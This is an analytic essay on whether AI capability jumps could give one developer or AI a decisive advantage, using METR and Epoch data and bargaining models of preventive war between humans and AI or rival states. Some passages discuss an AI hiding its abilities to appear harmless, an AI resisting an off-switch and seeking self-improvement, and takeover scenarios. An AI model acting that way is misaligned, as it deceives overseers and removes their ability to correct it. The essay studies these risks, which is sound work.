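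The trend is much better evidence than any single estimate, because the individual estimates are rough. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

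The same models look very different on other measures. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. *The Epoch Brief* of that week reports that the score beat the earlier trend and the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the old rate, a five-point gain would have taken about four months.

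Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, looks far more abrupt. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a result ARC Prize verified. It scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup.

Steady improvement can produce a leap like this if a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task wrong 20 percent of the time finishes the task about 1 percent of the time. If its error rate halves with each new version, its success rate rises from 1 percent to 12, 36, 60 and then 78. An index moves more evenly because it combines tests of different difficulty, and scores on those tests rise steeply at different times. Marcus gives the example of Claude Mythos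 in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. It had nearly outgrown METR's set of tasks, which alarmed many people, but it was not far off trend on Epoch's index.

Some measures of capability can also stay almost flat while others rise quickly. OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that these figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved enormously by GPT-6.2. Over those three years, the time horizon of OpenAI's models grew about ninetyfold, mostly because of later stages of training. One critic suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement method, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on.

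So whether AI has "jumped" depends a good deal on what one measures. The argument from efficiency gaps concerns abilities that let an agent take things. If the ability to break into other people's computers improves suddenly, smooth progress on an overall index offers little reassurance.

Progress in ordinary work has been slower and less even. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents can do reliably grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's chart suggests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and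 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models at the top of Epoch's index both fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Judgment seems to be a particular weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. For now this unevenness probably helps people, since an AI that is far ahead at only some tasks still has reasons to trade with them for the rest.

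### Why innovations might not spread

In 2008, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to take over most industries. He thought the closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone how computers could help people build better computers, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

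Yudkowsky offered human evolution as a counterexample, since our ancestors left the other apes behind. Hanson replied that useful genes can't easily cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees had no way to copy what humans had. Ideas spread between people all the time, through imitation and conversation, and this has limited how far ahead the first group to have an idea can get. He asked what would stop this from continuing.

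Yudkowsky thought it obvious that humans couldn't share in the important innovations, because these would be improvements to the AI's own mind. Other AIs might conceivably trade such improvements, but a human can't install a better cortex or faster neurons. By the time technology made that possible, an AI could use the same resources to build a much better brain from scratch.

Hanson wasn't satisfied. At the end of the thread, he wrote that he had been waiting for Yudkowsky to argue this very point. He asked why, in a society with several AIs, one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon spread to the others, and why even an unfriendly AI wouldn't use its discoveries for trade instead of war.

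Hanson and Yudkowsky both had a point, because they were talking about different gaps. Yudkowsky explained why people might fall behind no matter how freely AIs share with one another, but not why one AI would leave the other AIs behind, which was Hanson's question. The difference matters because some protections, such as the ability to move to a rival AI's territory, depend on the AIs being roughly equal.

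A leader can trade with everybody and keep most of its lead, but Hanson asks his question as if spreading and trading went together. Yudkowsky noted elsewhere in the debate that many software firms keep their code private and sell services based on it. AI companies now do the same. Anyone can pay to use Claude or GPT without learning how to build it, although a rival can learn something by training its own models on the answers.

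Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed much more closely about what makes competitors' fortunes diverge. Hanson listed fifteen factors. The best competitor pulls further ahead when earlier wins help it win again, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and when it can grab and defend a resource for much less than the resource is worth. Competitors stay closer together when they need one another's products, learn one another's secrets, follow common standards or own shares in one another. Hanson thought that information leaks had made the transitions to farming and industry more equal than earlier ones, and that this was a good sign.

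Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. He gave the most weight to how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He also pointed out that many actors can use the same good design, but an AI that takes over poorly defended computers can keep others out of them.

Neither gave the factors weights, so the list can't be used to predict how large a gap will be. In the AI industry, some of the factors favor small gaps and others favor large ones. The leading companies depend on many of the same chip suppliers, researchers move between them, and some developers publish their models for anyone to download. But companies now use AI to build AI, which is the feedback that worried Yudkowsky, and they have strong reasons to keep the results secret.

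### What a lag is worth

Suppose that a follower always reaches a level of capability L months after the leader, and that capability doubles every *d* months. The leader's advantage is then

gap = 2^(L/d)

The table uses METR's old doubling time of seven months and its new one of 3.6.

| Follower's lag | Gap if capability doubles every 7 months | Gap if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
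| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10.1 |

Faster progress widens the gap even when no agent jumps and the follower's lag stays the same. To hold the gap at 1.8 when the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6, the follower would have to cut its lag from six months to about three.

The lag itself grows if only the leader speeds up. If two companies start level, and one doubles its capability every 3.6 months while the other takes seven, then after a year the leader is three times as capable and the follower is almost six months behind. After two years, the leader is more than nine times as capable and the lag is nearly a year.

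In an earlier example, a strong agent held as much as its victim and used what it held twice as efficiently. It had reason to attack once it was 1.67 times as good as its victim at gathering. If time horizons measured efficiency in gathering, a rival three months behind that agent would be safe from it at the old pace of progress but not at the new one.

A model whose time horizon has doubled can do longer tasks, but it may need just as much energy and money as before to do the short ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it scored 5.7 percent higher than its predecessor on a combined index and cost twice as much to run. On that test, Anthropic's best model had become more capable but much less efficient. The trend can reverse quickly, since Fable 5.2 is cheaper per word than Fable 5 was.

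METR's original tasks also left out most of what gathering involves. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own caveats that none of the tasks involved other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized mistakes. Taking something from an owner who resists usually involves all of these. Witkin goes too far in saying that we learn almost nothing from the measure, because an agent that can't carry out a long plan is unlikely to carry out a theft that needs one. But nobody knows how efficiency grows with task length. If it grew with the square root, a six-month lag at the new pace would mean a gap of 1.8 rather than 3.2.

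### How far behind are the others?

Leads among public models are short. Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index eight days after Fable's release. The best models that anyone can download come from Chinese developers and trail the best closed models by some months.

The gap between public and unreleased models may matter more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three models that Anthropic had built but not released when METR reported on November 5. The first finished training in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three were better than anything the public had seen. So Anthropic had been at least three months ahead of its customers. Staff who used the best of these models estimated, on average,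 that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People tend to judge their own productivity poorly, and METR's estimate, that the pace of progress had doubled, is far more modest.

The acceleration is obvious only if we include unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single step up and no lasting change of pace. With the internal models included, Anthropic's scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

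That doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the speed-up is only 1.4 times when METR includes models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies'. The comparison also doesn't show how strong the other companies' unreleased models were.

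Access to the same model doesn't make its users equal either. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, while researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The ratio between the two rose from about 7.6 in September to 9.6 in October.

Others can use an intermediate stage only if they know about it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed its early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research, although Anthropic's August report had said otherwise. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but the public didn't learn of its doubts until November 5, and at the current pace, time horizons had doubled in the meantime.

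Developers can use hidden stages to study a model and strengthen their defences before anyone else has access to it. OpenAI says its documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77 percent between January and September 2026. Outside evaluators can also warn the public, as METR did. But both depend on the company, which chooses how much to spend on safety and which evaluators to let in. It is as if Ben's only warning about Ada's strength came from a surveyor she had invited to her farm, whose report she could edit.

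Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that explaining what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. That worry is reasonable, but it means the two benefits claimed in step 4 can conflict. If Anthropic published its methods, its rivals would catch up and the gap between companies would narrow, but everyone else would face several fast developers instead of one and have less time to prepare. If it keeps its methods secret, its lead lasts longer and outsiders know less about it.

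Publishing measurements without methods would avoid some of this conflict. Sarma and colleagues recommend following several indicators in real time, because yearly assessments would come too late if progress is fast. They also want developers to track how much of their research AI is doing, but expect companies to be reluctant to share such figures unless other companies do too. OpenAI now says the law should require companies to share them.

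None of this would help much if the AI hid what it could do. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to appear harmless for a year. Its developers, like everyone else, would then miss the intermediate stage.

### A slow takeoff with one winner

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that an actor could gain one even without the fast takeoff people often associate with it. The faster technology advances, the more progress a lead of a given number of months represents. If Anthropic really is making two years' progress in one, a six-month lead now equals a year of progress at the old rate. At ten times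 the old rate, it would equal five years.

The lead required depends on the resources the others have. Suppose the leader controls a fifth of the world's resources, and everyone else works together with the remaining four fifths. The leader can outproduce them only if it is more than four times as efficient, which by the lag formula takes a lead of two doubling times. If efficiency doubled every seven months, the leader would need a lead of 14 months, which would be hard to keep secret. If it doubled every 3.6 months, a little over seven months would be enough. If it doubled every month, the leader would need only two months, and an ordinary delay between training a model and releasing it can be longer than that.

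The leader also has a reason to keep its advantage. In the 2008 debate, Shulman considered the first firm to make cheap digital copies of human minds. While only that firm knows how, it gets a far higher return on research than anyone else. If it sells the technology, others will copy it and the profits will fall, so it does better to keep the technology for a while and use it to make further improvements. The economist James Miller replied that a rival with good prospects could borrow as much as it needed to catch up. Shulman answered that this works only while lenders can rely on being repaid, and a firm that dominated the world could ignore its debts.

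However, lags may shrink along with doubling times, because followers have AI too and copying is usually faster than inventing. Whether they can keep up probably depends on why they are behind. If they lack an idea, AI should help them find or steal it sooner. If they are waiting for chips or a power station, they may wait as many months as before while the leader, who already has both, gets further ahead.

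A lead in intelligence also takes time to turn into power. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. An agent of intelligence β picks the best hypothesis with probability β, and otherwise picks at random. If a share *r* of the hypotheses are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is β + (1 − β)*r*. When a tenth of the hypotheses are useful, a perfect agent (β = 1) makes discoveries about five times as fast as an agent with β = 0.1. When almost none are useful, it is nearly ten times as fast, but it can never exceed ten times, because that is the ratio of the two intelligences.

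Each test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is, so slow tests narrow the gap between agents. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time to learn everything it could when tests were slow and physical, compared with 9.4 when they were fast and digital. Requiring permission for certain steps also narrowed the gap. In the digital case, it reduced a very intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

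The ceiling follows partly from Luuk's assumptions. A leader with a hundred laboratories could run a hundred tests at once, and a very intelligent agent might need fewer tests because it could predict some of the results. But the model gives a good reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would be decisive if the leader first had to invent and build new weapons. Luuk accepts that this protection is weaker in purely digital work, where a failed attempt may take seconds. An agent with a short lead could therefore gain control of other people's computers long before it could gain control of their land.

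## Would others fight to prevent an expected jump?

A leader that needs time to turn its lead into power gives everyone else a reason to attack before it has finished. So Ben might burn down Ada's barn in summer if he expects her capability to jump in autumn.

Political scientists have studied the same situation between states. In their terms, a *power shift* is a change over time in each side's chance of winning, and a *preventive war* is one that a declining side launches to stop such a shift.

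### Why not make a deal?

Wars between rational opponents are puzzling because fighting destroys things the two sides could have divided. James Fearon, a political scientist, set out the puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) builds on his model. Two sides, A and B, are dividing a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p* and B wins it otherwise, but the war destroys a fraction *d* of the territory's value. A therefore expects *p*(1 − *d*) from a war.

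B can avoid the war by offering A exactly that much. B then keeps 1 − *p*(1 − *d*), instead of the (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) it would expect from fighting. This leaves B better off by *d*, which is everything that peace saves, since A gets the same either way. So B does better by giving in than by fighting, however strong A is. In Salib and Goldstein's figures, even a side that would almost certainly win a war can prefer a deal.

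One of Fearon's explanations for why wars happen anyway is that each side knows its own strength better than its opponent does and has reason to bluff. Powell accepts that this matters early in a conflict but doubts that it explains long ones. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. The explanation also doesn't fit Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted and became more ready to fight as it found out.

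Another explanation is a *commitment problem*, in which a side that will be stronger later can't bind itself now to a deal it will then want to break. In summer, Ada would promise Ben half the valley for ever if he left her barn alone, but Ben knows that nothing would make her keep that promise once autumn came.

The same problem can cause conflicts inside countries. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which the poor govern a democracy and a coup is worthwhile for the rich only during a recession. The poor would like to prevent a coup by promising several years of low taxes. But once the economy recovers, the rich can no longer threaten a coup, so the poor can raise taxes again. The rich expect this, so they launch the coup during the recession. Both groups would have done better if the poor could have guaranteed the low taxes.

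### When the declining side attacks

Another political scientist, Branislav Slantchev, has a two-round version of the model that keeps the algebra short. Suppose Ben is the declining side. He would win a war today with probability *p*, but his chance will fall by D before the next round. He and Ada are dividing this round's benefits, *b*, and all later benefits, F. Their combined war costs are *c*.

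If Ben attacks now, the winner takes all the present and future benefits. He expects *p*(*b* + F), minus his own war costs.

If he waits, the most that Ada can give him this round is all of *b*. In the next round, she could fight with a 1 − *p* + D chance of winning, so she will insist on at least (1 − *p* + D)F minus her own war costs. That leaves Ben with at most (*p* − D)F plus her war costs. He therefore attacks if

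*p*(*b* + F) − his costs > *b* + (*p* − D)F + her costs

The two *p*F terms cancel, which leaves

D × F > *b*(1 − *p*) + *c*

The left side is what Ben loses by letting the shift happen. On the right, *b*(1 − *p*) is the most Ada can add to his expected winnings this round by giving him everything, and *c* is what the two of them save by not fighting. She can't offer more because she doesn't have next year's harvest yet. If she could pay him in advance, or make a promise that a court would enforce next year, he would have no reason to attack.

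In the table, *p* is 0.9 and *b* is 1. In the last two rows, which this report adds for illustration, the benefits continue for seven more rounds rather than stopping after one, as they do in Slantchev's version.

| Fall in Ben's chance (D) | Later benefits (F) | War costs (*c*) | D × F | *b*(1 − *p*) + *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | War |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Peace |
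| 0.1 | 7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | War |
| 0.1 | 7 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.7 | Peace |

When little depends on the future, a large fall in Ben's chance leads to war but a small one doesn't. The small fall also leads to war when seven more harvests depend on who is stronger. There is peace again in the last row because the war would destroy a fifth of all eight harvests.

War is unavoidable when the condition is met, but Ben and Ada might also fight when it isn't. The condition assumes that Ben will get the best terms Ada could accept next round. If he expects worse terms, he will attack over a smaller shift.

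Ben attacks because he is strong today. If he had only one chance in ten of winning, waiting couldn't lower that chance by more than 0.1. With seven more harvests at stake and war costs of 0.2, D × F would be at most 0.7 and the right side would be 1.1, so he wouldn't attack. An agent that is already far behind has little reason to start a preventive war, because its position can't get much worse.

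Powell adds a reason to attack that doesn't require any further shift. If Ben has to pay for guards every year to keep Ada off his land, he may prefer one risky fight to paying them for ever. A widening gap would strengthen this motive if defending against a more capable neighbour costs more each year.

### One large step or many small ones

Slantchev points out that splitting a shift into steps can restore peace. In the first row, Ben's chance falls by 0.7 all at once, which leads to war. If it falls by 0.1 at a time and the two sides bargain again after each fall, every step is like the second row, and Ada reaches the same final strength without a fight. This would support step 4 of the argument well, because it gives the intermediate stages a use even if Ben builds no defences in them.

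However, Colin Krainin proved in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist. The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how far ahead each side looks. In the two-round version, only one more round of benefits depends on each step. In Krainin's setting, benefits continue indefinitely and the decline lasts many rounds, so the declining side compares fighting today with its position at the end of the decline. Steps that are each too small to fight over can therefore add up to a loss worth fighting over.

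Another invented example shows how much speed matters. Ben and Ada divide a harvest of 1 every year for ever, and a war would destroy a fifth of every harvest from then on. Ben's chance of winning a war falls from 0.9 to 0.2 over *n* years and then stays there. If he fights now, he can expect 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, of all present and future harvests. If he waits, he can get at most the whole of each harvest until the shift is complete and 36 percent of each one after that, because Ada could then get 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, by fighting.

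With δ again standing for patience from one year to the next, Ben attacks if

0.72 > 1 − 0.64 × δⁿ

which means that δⁿ has to be greater than about 0.44.

| Time the shift takes | Patience above which Ben attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.44 |
| 7 years | 0.89 |
| 70 years | 0.988 |

The slower the shift, the more patient Ben has to be before he will fight, because Ada has more harvests to offer him before she becomes strong and the bad years are further off. With a patience of 0.95, he would attack if the shift took seven years but not if it took seventy. A slow shift therefore protects the peace only if it is slow compared with how far ahead the declining side looks. A government that cares about its country's position in thirty years might fight over a shift that a government worried about the next election would ignore.

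The speed of the decline hardly matters if the sides are very patient. Powell shows that they fight over a single shift if D(1 − *d*) > *d*. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, D has to be more than 0.25. In the example, the same threshold applies to the total decline, however many steps it takes. If war would destroy half of everything or more, no decline is large enough to justify it, because a probability can't fall by more than 1.

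A gradual shift in power is safer when it comes from concessions. In a 1996 paper, which Powell also discusses, Fearon considered states that bargain over something that gives them power, such as land. Each concession makes the other side stronger and leads to further demands. Fearon showed that the side making concessions never fights if a small concession always causes only a small change in the chance of winning, because the other side keeps its demands just low enough that giving in is no worse than fighting.

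War becomes possible if one small concession changes the balance of power abruptly, for example because the land includes a mountain pass. In Fearon's version, an abrupt change of any size could be enough. Powell traces this to an assumption that makes the costs of war negligible compared with an endless stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a fixed share *d* of the benefits, the abrupt change has to be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to ensure a war, which is again 0.25 when *d* is a fifth. Few rivers or hills matter that much. But even when Fearon's model predicts peace, the weaker side can give up a great deal without ever having a good moment to resist.

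Powell doubts that differences in economic growth usually shift military power fast enough to cause war in this way. Under the earlier assumption that the odds of winning equal the ratio of two agents' efficiencies in gathering, if two equal countries grow apart by 2 percent a year, the slower one's chance of winning takes about 55 years to fall from 0.5 to 0.25. If one country's efficiency doubled every 3.6 months (METR's latest doubling time for AI time horizons) while the other's stayed the same, the same fall would take less than six months. The other country would probably improve too, and time horizons are a poor measure of military strength. But Powell's doubt depends on the pace of ordinary growth, so it would be much weaker if military power came to depend on AI.

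### Preventive wars in the laboratory

In experiments, people fight over power shifts even when only small sums are at stake. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Dustin Tingley had people repeatedly divide resources while their bargaining strength changed. When they were more likely to meet again, they reached wasteful outcomes more often. A longer future gave the declining player more to lose by waiting, just as raising F does in the formula, whereas in most repeated games, including Hauser and colleagues' common fund, it helps people cooperate.

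Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, used a two-stage game. In each stage, the rising player makes an offer and the declining player accepts it or fights. The rising player becomes more likely to win a fight between the first stage and the second. Declining players fought less often when this shift was smaller, and when the rising player could commit to a deal. High costs of fighting could almost eliminate the wars, depending on the rising player's first offer.

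All of this fits the bargaining model well, but Abbink and colleagues also found fewer wars when players interacted repeatedly, which seems to contradict Tingley. The studies probably involve different kinds of repetition. A longer future raises the stakes of a war if that single war settles who gets the benefits of all later rounds. But when players repeat the whole game with the same partner, the rising player can earn a reputation for keeping promises. Ada can become vastly stronger only once, so she can't earn Ben's trust that way.

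Abbink and colleagues' result about smaller shifts only partly supports the claim that jumps are dangerous. Step 4 compares a large shift made all at once with an equally large one spread over many stages, and that comparison can't be made in a game with only one shift. Communication also reduced the number of wars, which the simple model doesn't predict, since both players already know the odds. People may keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them, or at least expect each other to. It would be unwise to assume the same of an AI that doesn't care about people.

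### When the rising side is an AI

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason about strategy, and are about as powerful as humanity. Humanity would be the declining side, so it might attack before AI became too strong, or AI might foresee this and attack first.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a power shift. Developers can fairly predictably make AI systems more accurate by using more data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. And AI systems may speed up their own improvement. He thinks sudden gains are among the most dangerous, because Fearon showed that rational agents can often avoid conflict by bargaining when power shifts continuously.

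The conclusion is plausible, but the support for it is weaker than it looks. Fearon's result concerns power that changes because of concessions, and Krainin's shows that continuous shifts can cause wars too. The sudden gains that Goldstein describes were in test scores, which can jump even if a model improves steadily. Abruptly learning to do arithmetic also wouldn't make an AI abruptly more likely to win a war, though learning to break into military computers might.

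Goldstein also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who lists sudden changes that made war more likely, such as the completion of Russia's trans-Siberian railway in 1904 and Iraq's nuclear programme, which Israel bombed in 1981. A list like this can't show how often sudden changes lead to war, because it leaves out those that didn't. The United States, for example, considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but let China test its first bomb in 1964.

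Levy's explanation of why speed matters is more useful. Leaders take a fast shift as a sign that they will end up far behind. They also have less time to strengthen their own forces, find allies or reach an understanding with the rising power, which leaves them fewer alternatives to attacking. This adds to the argument from efficiency gaps, because a jump takes away the peaceful responses first, and a side with time for only one quick response may choose a violent one.

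People might also misjudge their chances. Goldstein expects AI systems' strength to be hard to measure, since nobody has fought such a war before and multiple-choice test scores are a poor guide to who would win one. Many people may assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so put their own chance of victory close to 1. They might then see no reason to offer a deal, but they might also see no reason to start a preventive war, since they wouldn't expect their position to weaken.

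Some of the most important bargains between people and AI would themselves shift power. An AI has reason to want the right to improve itself and to resist having an off-switch. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either, because even a limited right to self-improvement brings a limited power shift. But on Fearon's account, a limited shift keeps the peace as long as each concession changes the balance only a little. People could allow an AI a small improvement, see how the AI uses it, and then decide whether to allow another. The danger is that they would agree to every step and end up with no power at all, or that a single improvement would shift power by a large amount.

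#### Capping AI's growth

Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, and ruling out recursive self-improvement by limiting how much AI systems can improve other AI systems. Slower growth makes D smaller in each round, which is enough to prevent an attack if the sides look only a little way ahead. For patient sides, the total decline matters more. In the earlier example, slowing the shift from seven years to seventy would stop a side with a patience of 0.95 from attacking, but not one with a patience of 0.99. An upper limit on AI's power would reassure both if they believed in it.

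Rising powers have sometimes accepted such limits. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, points out that states create demilitarised zones and abandon weapons programmes to avoid being attacked. He asks why they don't always do so, since a state that limited its own future power would remove the reason for a preventive war. With AI, competition is probably part of the reason. A developer or country that accepts a cap may fall behind one that doesn't, so it needs to know that its rivals have accepted one too.

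The second half of Goldstein's proposal, a ban on AI systems improving AI, has also become harder to carry out. AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, so a ban would now mean stopping work that is under way.

#### Stepping on ant-hills

Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power. He thinks strategic models are no longer interesting when one side is vastly stronger, and compares such a conflict to people stepping on ant-hills. As the gap between the two sides approaches its limit, the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting, so it has no reason to offer a deal.

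This is right about what happens after a jump, but people would decide before the jump whether to attack. Suppose they would have a 0.9 probability of winning a war against AI today and expect to have no chance after a jump. By Powell's test for patient sides, they would attack if the war would destroy less than about 47 percent of everything. The more certain they are that a jump would leave them powerless, the more destruction they would accept to prevent it.

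Such a war might also be hard to limit. In wars between states, each side often spares the other's cities and civilians in the hope of sparing its own. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no cities or civilians to protect, and that their data centres may be inside human cities. In his example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If one side fights a limited war while the other fights a total one, the first gets nothing and the second gets 0.3. Each side would therefore limit the war only if it expected the other to do the same, and the two would have no shared history on which to base that expectation.

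#### Promises that AI could keep

The commitment problem might be smaller for AI than for people. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that advanced AI systems could make credible commitments that humans can't, for example by letting others inspect their internal workings or by handing their decisions to a successor trained to keep a deal. If an AI could prove that it would still keep an agreement once it was much stronger, people would have less reason to attack it before then.

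However, DiGiovanni models bargaining between two AI systems, and people may be unable to check such a proof. The ability to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. If one agent has committed to accepting no less than 50 percent of a resource and another has committed to taking 70 percent, neither can back down. An AI's promise would also be hard to rely on if the AI could later find a way around it, which becomes more likely as the AI becomes more capable.

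### When states expect a rival to jump

Much of the recent work on preventive war and AI concerns human governments, mainly those of the United States and China. A government might attack because it expects a rival's AI to give that rival a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it is far from clear that AI could provide such an advantage, partly because a country would also need to protect itself from nuclear retaliation. But a government that expects its rival to gain this advantage might still attack, even if it is wrong.

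Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that others would fight to prevent an expected jump. Superintelligent AI is still a theoretical possibility, and many policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's AI programme, and bombing data centres would mean going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. The first reason may not last, because METR's public findings give any government that reads them some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

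Nuclear weapons are a better reason, because a full nuclear war would probably destroy more than half of what the two countries were fighting over, and in the bargaining model no power shift justifies a war that destructive. But a government might expect a smaller strike not to escalate. If it saw a 10 percent chance that an attack on data centres would lead to a war that destroyed everything, the expected loss would be about a tenth, and by Powell's test a fall of only 0.11 in its chance of winning would justify fighting. The test overstates the temptation to strike, because it assumes that the winner takes everything, while a strike might only delay the rival's programme by a year or two.

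Rendall and colleagues also point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war to stop a change in the balance of power. They think a government would be especially likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself at an accelerating pace. Taiwan makes many of the world's advanced chips, so a race to build AI could also make the existing dispute over the island more dangerous.

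AI could create an advantage for whichever side attacks first. Powell treats this as another kind of power shift, because a side that waits gives its opponent the chance to strike. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, patient sides will fight when their chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if they strike first than if they are struck first. Some analysts fear that AI could find and destroy a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers. Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence that tried to do this. Rendall and colleagues reply that governments might be quick to attack in a crisis even if the fear were unfounded.

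All this depends on governments seeing the jump coming. If a developer kept its progress completely secret, no one would attack it, but no one could prepare or make a deal either. Partial secrecy could be worse, because an AI's abilities are harder to assess than a stock of missiles or aircraft, and a worried government might attack a rival that was nowhere near a jump.

### Showing restraint

The leading country could try to convince its rivals that it would leave them alone even if it could dominate them. Patell and Guest call this *restraint*, and examine how the United States might do it. In their view, restraint would serve the United States' own interests, since it would benefit from avoiding a war even if it were likely to win. At times during the Cold War, the United States arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable when it could have tried to gain the ability to win.

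A rival that sees the United States spend a fortune on reassurance learns very little about whether the country is peaceful or aggressive. Either type would pay to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable. An aggressive United States would pay at least as much as a peaceful one, because it has more to gain from reaching the point where it can dominate everyone.

A public promise is slightly better, because breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But American voters may not mind if their government benefits from breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries can do little to punish a state that no longer needs them.

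Patell and Guest see more potential in costs that a country recovers only if it keeps its word. The United States could place assets in escrow, to be forfeited if it attacked. The difficulty is making the deposit large enough. A deposit equal to six months of American output would be enormous today. But if the jump in AI that made the promise necessary also made the economy ten times larger, the same deposit would be worth less than three weeks' output, and an aggressive government might gladly give it up.

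The United States might instead make an attack impossible by building AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or refuse to help. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo much of its refusal training. Rivals would have to check the AI systems they know about and confirm that there were no secret ones. Even a harmless AI might help invent a technology that people could use as a weapon, or help build a successor with weaker safeguards.

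A country's intentions can also change. The next president may want different things, and overwhelming power might change what the current one wants. Institutions and regular diplomacy could help with this, but no state has ever had that kind of power, so rivals have no track record to judge by.

These obstacles are greatest if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest argue that real governments will be much less sure. Those governments may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain it, or that the United States would use it to destroy them. If a rival thinks each of these three things is 50 percent likely, given the ones before, it sees a one in eight chance of being destroyed. Measures that cut the third probability to 25 percent would reduce that chance to one in sixteen, which might be enough to prevent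 an attack even though the rival still didn't trust the United States much.

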